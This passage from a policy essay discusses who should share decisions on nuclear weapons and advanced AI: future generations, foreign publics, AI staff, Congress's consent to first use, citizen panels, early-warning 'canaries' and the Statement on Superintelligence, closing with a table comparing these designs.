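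This is a good reason not to let Tuvalu order the United States to disarm, because Ukrainians or South Koreans might suffer if the ban's supporters are wrong and deterrence does prevent wars. It is a much weaker reason to ignore Tuvalu. A government's duty to its own citizens can justify many risks to them, since they can vote it out, but it can't by itself justify risks to people who never asked for its protection, or excuse the government from explaining those risks to them.

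The reply also fits some nuclear states badly. North Korea's leaders claim a duty of defence too, and North Koreans can't remove them.

### Who is missing from nuclear policy circles

*Still Behind the Curve* (2019), a study by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, found that women made up about a third of the diplomats at large disarmament meetings and about a fifth of the members of smaller expert groups. It also found that men led about three quarters of the delegations at a 2019 meeting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The campaign group Article 36 found in 2016 that poorer countries were also less likely to attend or speak at such meetings.

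Interviews can help show what keeps people out of security policy. For *The "Consensual Straitjacket"* (2019), the think tank New America interviewed 23 women who had worked in American nuclear and arms control policy. They described a small, closed field that expected newcomers to master its jargon and discouraged unusual ideas. These women had mostly succeeded, so the study may understate the difficulties of those who left. New America also didn't interview men for comparison, and some may well have felt the same pressure to conform.

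Money can also narrow the range of views. Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas (2022), in *No such thing as a free donation?*, found that leading foreign policy think tanks commonly took money from governments or companies with an interest in nuclear weapons. Interviewees said this funding affected what analysts felt free to write. A government that consults several think tanks may therefore hear fewer independent opinions than it thinks.

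None of these studies shows that a more varied group would choose safer policies. A delegation with equal numbers of men and women from the same ministry might still defend the same position. The stronger arguments for including more people are that it is fairer and that it can reveal what insiders have overlooked.

### People not yet born

Philosophers disagree about whether human extinction would wrong the people who would otherwise have lived. People who will live with the results of a smaller catastrophe have a much simpler claim. Goodin thinks their interests must count under the affected-interests principle, but they can't vote.

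Parents can speak for their children fairly well because they know them and care about them. Goodin shows why this fails over longer periods. If each person has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, someone alive today will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, 300 years from now. Goodin gives the figure as 256, but ten doublings make 1,024, which strengthens his argument. Each of those descendants will have 1,024 ancestors among people alive today. Nobody can be expected to know what so many strangers will want, or to feel specially responsible for them.

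He suggests a country could instead have a commissioner for the future, whose powers would come from a law setting out what the government must and must not do to later generations. A majority could still ignore the commissioner or abolish the post. Goodin thinks doing so would be undemocratic, however many people voted for it, because it would exclude people who have a right to be counted.

Majorities have sometimes created offices to represent future generations, even though future people can't vote. Hungary appointed a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2008 and merged the office into that of the general ombudsman at the start of 2012. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, and public bodies there must publish a response to the commissioner's recommendations, which gives future people something close to a right to a reply. The Welsh commissioner's role doesn't cover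 nuclear weapons, because the British government controls defence.

Giving votes to a representative of future people would be riskier. By Adrian Kent's crude estimate, future people could outnumber those alive today by about 10 million to one. If votes were allocated by population, their representative would win every time. The representative would also have to guess what future people would want, since they might be grateful to us for keeping nuclear weapons or for building AI quickly. Robert Dahl's objection to guardians would apply in full, because future people could never remove a representative who got it wrong.

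### AI executives and staff

Under Collins and Evans's rule, the people who build advanced AI count as experts on the technical argument but as ordinary citizens on how much risk everyone else should bear. Their financial stake complicates this. If every kind of stake earned people influence, a founder with shares worth billions would have an enormous say. Warren's test avoids that result because nobody needs billions of dollars to govern their own life. Executives can still be heard without voting. When the US Food and Drug Administration consults outside advisers on a new medicine, the manufacturer presents its trials and answers questions but doesn't vote. An AI company could have the same role in a decision about releasing a dangerous model.

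Chief executives are freer to testify than their staff. An executive chooses what to disclose, but employees may lose their jobs if they disagree in public. More than 1,000 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but they did so alongside colleagues and even some bosses. An engineer who is alone in finding a test result alarming is in a much weaker position. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, mainly those who assess or manage serious safety incidents, but someone outside those teams could easily notice a problem first.

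### Foreign publics and AI policy

About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, whose companies build many of the most capable AI models. If one of those models caused a global disaster, the other 96% would have had no vote on the government that allowed it. Europeans can still influence American developers, because companies that sell their models in the European Union have to follow its AI Act. Kenyans have an equally good claim to a say, but they have less influence because their market is much smaller.

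American officials can fairly reply that foreigners would be poor judges of American interests, and that some live under governments that want the United States to fall behind. These are good reasons to deny foreigners a veto, but not to leave a policy's effects on people abroad out of the Super Intelligence Force's report to the president.

A world vote on AI could well favour faster development than Americans want, rather than support those who want to slow it down. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. This evidence is imperfect because the question was about everyday products rather than superhuman AI, and online samples in poorer countries tend to be richer and more urban than the population. Campaigners who invoke humanity to justify a pause, and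 companies that invoke it to justify going faster, are speaking for billions of people whom nobody has asked.

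## Ways to share the decision

How much outsiders can share in a decision depends partly on how much time there is to make it. A right to be heard does little for them if officials must decide before they can speak.

### Minutes, months and years

A president who learns that missiles are on their way has only minutes to choose from plans that others have already written. The choice between experts and the public comes earlier, when the country writes those plans and decides whether to rely on missiles that it must launch quickly or lose.

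Other decisions allow weeks or months, such as whether a company should release a finished AI model or a journal should print a dangerous paper. The H5N1 bird flu papers took about six months to get from the American board's first recommendation to full publication. Independent experts can study the evidence in that time, but it is hardly long enough to recruit a citizens' panel, teach it the subject and hear its answer. This gives experts an advantage unless citizens have helped to set the rules beforehand or a panel is already sitting.

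Governments usually take years to change the size of an arsenal, negotiate a treaty or ban a line of research, such as work on mirror bacteria, so lack of time is no reason to keep anyone out of these decisions. People can also learn a good deal in a year, which weakens any argument from officials that the public knows too little.

Putting off a decision that could be made slowly can also mean that someone has to make it quickly later. For example, if a country never settles whether its president may use nuclear weapons first, he will decide that himself in a crisis.

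### Asking Congress before first use

Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, both Democrats, want Congress to decide whether the United States uses nuclear weapons first. They first introduced their bill in 2016, when Barack Obama was president, and meant it to bind every president, according to Council for Livable World's *Senator Markey and Rep. Lieu Introduce the Restricting First Use* (2017). Markey introduced the latest Senate version, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, in January 2025.

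The bill would ban spending federal funds on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike in the declaration. A strike would count as first use unless the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, had both first confirmed to the president that there had been a nuclear strike on the United States, its territories or certain allies.

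The bill's spending ban could restrain the use of weapons that taxpayers have already bought, because it would make an unauthorised first strike unlawful, and officers must refuse unlawful orders. But it would depend on a few officers recognising such an order and refusing it within minutes, perhaps while the president's lawyers told them that the law was unconstitutional.

The bill's effect also depends on how it defines first use. It is unclear whether missiles still in the air would count as a nuclear strike. On a strict reading they would not, so the president could no longer launch on a warning, which is a much bigger change than stopping him from starting a nuclear war. The bill takes its list of allies from arms export law, which names the NATO countries and a few others, such as Japan and South Korea. Ukraine isn't among them, so an American nuclear response to a Russian nuclear attack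 on Ukraine would count as first use.

Opponents can object that Congress has not declared war since 1942, and that debating a nuclear strike would warn the enemy, who might fire first. South Korea might also build its own bomb if it doubted that the United States would use nuclear weapons to stop an invasion. Supporters can reply that first use should be difficult, and that under the Constitution, Congress decides whether to start a war. The idea that the threat of first use prevents invasions is another claim about deterrence that nobody has been able to test.

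The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Supporters could reintroduce it, but President Trump could veto it. Even if it became law, the president alone would still decide whether to retaliate. Van Buuren concludes in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that a country can avoid some conflicts between nuclear weapons and democracy, including the concentration of power in one leader, but that no nuclear strategy makes nuclear weapons compatible enough with democracy.

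### Benedict's wider programme

Kennette Benedict, who ran the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists from 2005 to 2015, made consent by Congress the first of six proposals in an essay for the Ploughshares Fund's 2019 report *A New Vision*. Her other five are:

- The government should publish more about its arsenal, including how ready the weapons are to launch and its plans for war.
- Independent experts, especially former officials, should challenge policy in public.
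- Candidates should have to discuss nuclear weapons in every election, from city councils upwards.
- Schools, universities and museums should teach people about the weapons.
- Americans should work with citizens of other countries, particularly those with nuclear weapons.

Benedict recalls that when she asked experts with security clearances about nuclear weapons, they would answer, "if only you knew, you would understand, but I can't tell you."

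Except for the first, her proposals are mostly habits rather than procedures. They set no deadlines, and officials could ignore what the better-informed citizens said. They would still make a consent law work better, because without them legislators would vote on a first strike knowing little about its effects. Her call to publish war plans is broader than necessary, since citizens can judge a plan from the kinds of target and the expected deaths.

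Benedict also mentions a 2019 bill by Representative Adam Smith and Senator Elizabeth Warren that would rule out first use altogether. Markey and Lieu would instead give Congress the power to decide whether to allow it.

### A thousand citizens for a year

Robert Dahl suggested giving ordinary people a larger role through a "minipopulus". Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, trace the idea to a 1970 book and quote his fuller 1989 version, in which about a thousand citizens, chosen by lot, would study one issue for perhaps a year and then announce their choices. They would meet remotely, hold hearings, commission research and draw on a committee of specialists. A separate minipopulus could choose the issues, so that a government or company couldn't pick only questions that suited it.

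Researchers now call such bodies mini-publics, but most are far smaller than Dahl wanted. In a database kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Spada and Peixoto found that the median mini-public had 40 members and only six had more than 800. Size matters most when opinion is fairly evenly divided. If 60% of a country favours a policy, a random panel of 40 will start without a majority in favour about 1 time in 8, while for a random panel of 1,000 the chance is close to zero.

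Even a larger panel may not represent the public, because many people decline the invitation and those who accept may differ from those who don't. Members also influence one another, so a second panel might reach a different conclusion even if it began with the same views. Spada and Peixoto suggest running several panels independently and combining their results, though they admit this would be expensive. They also suggest defending panels on the more modest grounds that they can include people whom existing institutions exclude and can stop organised minorities from dominating.

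A citizens' panel could be useful in nuclear policy even if it were a poor sample of the country, because it would still include many people whose careers didn't depend on a missile programme. But a thousand people can't keep a secret, so they would have to rely on public facts and official summaries. Under Dahl's plan, the panel would only announce its choices, and a government could ignore them.

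### Canaries for AI

Coal miners took canaries underground because bad air would affect the birds first. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, want experts to identify advances in AI that would give a similar early warning, so that the public has time to discuss what is coming. (Cremer also co-wrote *Democratising Risk*.) Their method has four steps:

1. Choose an event to watch for, such as AI that performs as well as an average adult on the skills that most paid work needs.
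2. Ask experts from several fields what stands in the way. Researchers should describe the limits of the methods they use every day, because they know more about those than about the distant future.
3. Have the experts draw a map, with an arrow from each advance to the others it would make possible.
4. Pick out the advances with many arrows leading from them, and any that block the only route to something important. These are the canaries.

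When developers reached a canary, or early warning sign, citizens and specialists would meet to discuss that development. Experts would therefore largely decide when an issue needed public attention, and the public would help decide what to do about it.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method using interviews with 25 experts. One canary was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations. They thought it might let AI learn continually and plan further ahead. They drew the map themselves instead of bringing the experts together to do it, so the map is only an illustration.

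Cremer and Whittlestone's other illustration shows how little time a canary might give. They supposed that chatbots' poor conversation was the main thing holding back people who manipulate elections. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, less than two years after the paper, and the British and Belgian citizens' panels on AI met at least a year after its release. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that very rapid progress could follow some canaries, and that their map could be wrong or could speed up dangerous research by showing developers what to work on next. They would tolerate some false alarms to avoid missing a real warning, though too many might teach people to ignore them.

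The proposal doesn't require anyone to convene a panel or wait for its answer. A legislature could require both by specifying in law the warning sign that would trigger the panel, recruiting the panel beforehand and delaying a model's release until the panel reported. One possible sign is the share of AI research that AI does itself. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this share.

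### A duty to answer

Another option is to give independent experts access to the evidence and require the government to respond to them. This goes further than Benedict's hope that former officials will speak out. She names William Perry and Daniel Ellsberg, whose memoirs describe nuclear policy from the inside, but these were published long after the decisions.

The United States already requires a public response to safety advice in one area of nuclear policy. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988, checks safety at the sites where the Energy Department makes and handles nuclear weapons. Its staff can see secret information. When the board makes a formal recommendation, the Secretary of Energy must publicly accept or reject it, normally within 45 days. The board has no say over how many weapons the country needs or when to use them.

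A similar body could assess how carrying out a war plan would affect the world's harvests, or whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded the second question. Governments have no such duty to respond to either of the two UN scientific panels.

A minister can satisfy the duty with an empty reply, such as the British government's remark that nobody needs a panel to know nuclear war would be devastating. To prevent this, the law would have to require the government to address each finding and give its reasons, and legislators would have to read those reasons. A president who disliked the assessors could also leave their seats empty. Even if it works well, this design brings in more experts but gives the public only better information.

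### Two conditions for superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, would give scientists and the public a part in the same decision. It calls for a ban on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would stay in place until there is both a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, from people as different as Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Mike Mullen, a former Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

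Scientists and the public would each have a veto over lifting the ban, and governments could keep it even if both agreed to lift it. Imposing the ban wouldn't require either group's agreement, so the arrangement favours caution. That is easy to defend if a mistaken release could kill everyone while a mistaken delay can be ended. It is harder to defend if the delay lets a less careful country develop the technology first, or if people die waiting for medicine that would have saved them.

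The two vetoes resemble Dahl's division between technical and moral knowledge, but judging whether something can be done "safely" takes both. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi explains that he signed although he doubts anyone can prove a superintelligence safe. He thinks developers can at most reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If scientists decide what level is acceptable, they take over the public's part of the decision. The public could instead set the largest acceptable risk, and scientists could then judge whether developers had stayed within it.

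### Who would certify consensus?

The Statement doesn't name anyone to certify a scientific consensus. No one could honestly certify one now, because a quarter of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 25% or more. Whether there was a consensus would be harder to judge later, if most researchers were reassured but some were not. A few holdouts could keep the ban in place indefinitely if consensus meant near-unanimity, but if a simple majority were enough, the companies could influence the result because they employ so many of the researchers.

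An international panel could make the judgment instead. Yoshua Bengio's group, which writes the International AI Safety Report, has the expertise, but Bengio signed the Statement, so the companies might not accept him as neutral. The UN also has an AI panel, but the United States voted against appointing it and might therefore reject its judgment.

### How would anyone measure public support?

The institute's own poll shows how much public support can depend on the way answers are counted. In the announcement *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He apparently counted everyone except the 5% who wanted fast development with little regulation, although only 64% had opposed building superhuman AI before it was proven safe.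 A government that wanted to lift the ban could count its supporters just as loosely.

"Buy-in" is also weaker than informed consent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, remembers people at the company saying, "We need to sell the public on AGI". A good advertising campaign might be enough to meet a condition based on a poll, but it would be less likely to sway several of Dahl's citizen bodies, whose members could question the company's critics.

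The Statement also doesn't specify which countries' people must agree. In the same announcement, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, says developers haven't asked humanity for permission and the institute has, but the institute polled only Americans. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by another signatory, calls for global consensus because everyone would share the risks but not the benefits. Requiring every country to agree would let one government block the project forever, while requiring only a majority of the world's people would let them approve it even if most Americans objected.

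### Critics and signatories

Thezvi reports that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the Statement silly and counterproductive. Ball argued that any real policy to carry it out would be much less pleasant to sign, because stopping superintelligence everywhere would need a global body with almost unchecked power. He also couldn't see how existing research could continue under a ban that lasted until someone proved superintelligence safe. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, called it a "Stop AI" letter.

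The signatories mostly answered that a statement of aims doesn't have to be a law. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour rules are far easier to apply. The blogger Scott Alexander thought people must first show that they care, and others can then work out a plan. He also asked why even the plan Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, which defends a different, shorter statement, argues that any ban can end once scientists and the public favour ending it. It concedes that a ban might last too long, as some people think restrictions on nuclear power have.

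Ball's worry looks stronger when compared with an actual plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes how such a ban could prohibit training any AI model using more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. By the paper's figures, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Yet thezvi had predicted that no reasonable version of the ban would substantially affect AI development for the next few years.

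Scher and colleagues defend the low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They would also restrict some AI research, track specialised chips and send inspectors to monitor them. They admit that the plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, but they think an AI race would be worse. The United States and China would be the first members of the council governing the agreement, so two governments would hold the power that the Statement would give to scientists and the public.

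One of thezvi's readers asked whether any technology had ever met both conditions, agreement among scientists and agreement among the public. Recombinant DNA came close in Cambridge, where most biologists thought the work could go ahead with precautions and a board of residents agreed. But that was only one city, and its council could inspect the nearby laboratory.

### Comparing the designs

| | Speed | Protection of secrets | Competence | Breadth of participation | Enforceability |
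|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of Congress | Too slow for a sudden crisis | Weak if Congress debates a strike openly | Depends on what legislators know beforehand | Elected legislators | Strong in law, if officers refuse unlawful orders |
| Minipopulus | About a year | Good, because it uses only public facts | Good after study, if the witnesses are varied | About 1,000 citizens chosen by lot | None, since it only advises |
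| Canaries | Months, if a panel is ready | Difficult when the signs appear inside companies | Experts spot the sign, citizens weigh the response | Experts, then a citizens' panel | None without a new law |
| Assessment with a duty to answer | Weeks or months | Good, if assessors have clearance | High on facts, no special authority on values | Narrow | The government must reply but need not act |
| Double condition | Years, perhaps decades | Inspections could expose secrets | Scientists judge safety, the public judges whether to proceed | Potentially the whole world | Needs a treaty with inspections |

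Consent by Congress and the double condition are the two designs that could block a decision, and no government has adopted either. Officials give up much less under a duty to answer, which probably helps explain why the Energy Department already has one.

Some of the designs could fill gaps in others. Independent assessors could certify scientific consensus, and citizen bodies in several countries could judge whether the public really agreed. But both groups would have to be in place already, because a company about to release an AI model would not wait a year while governments recruited them.
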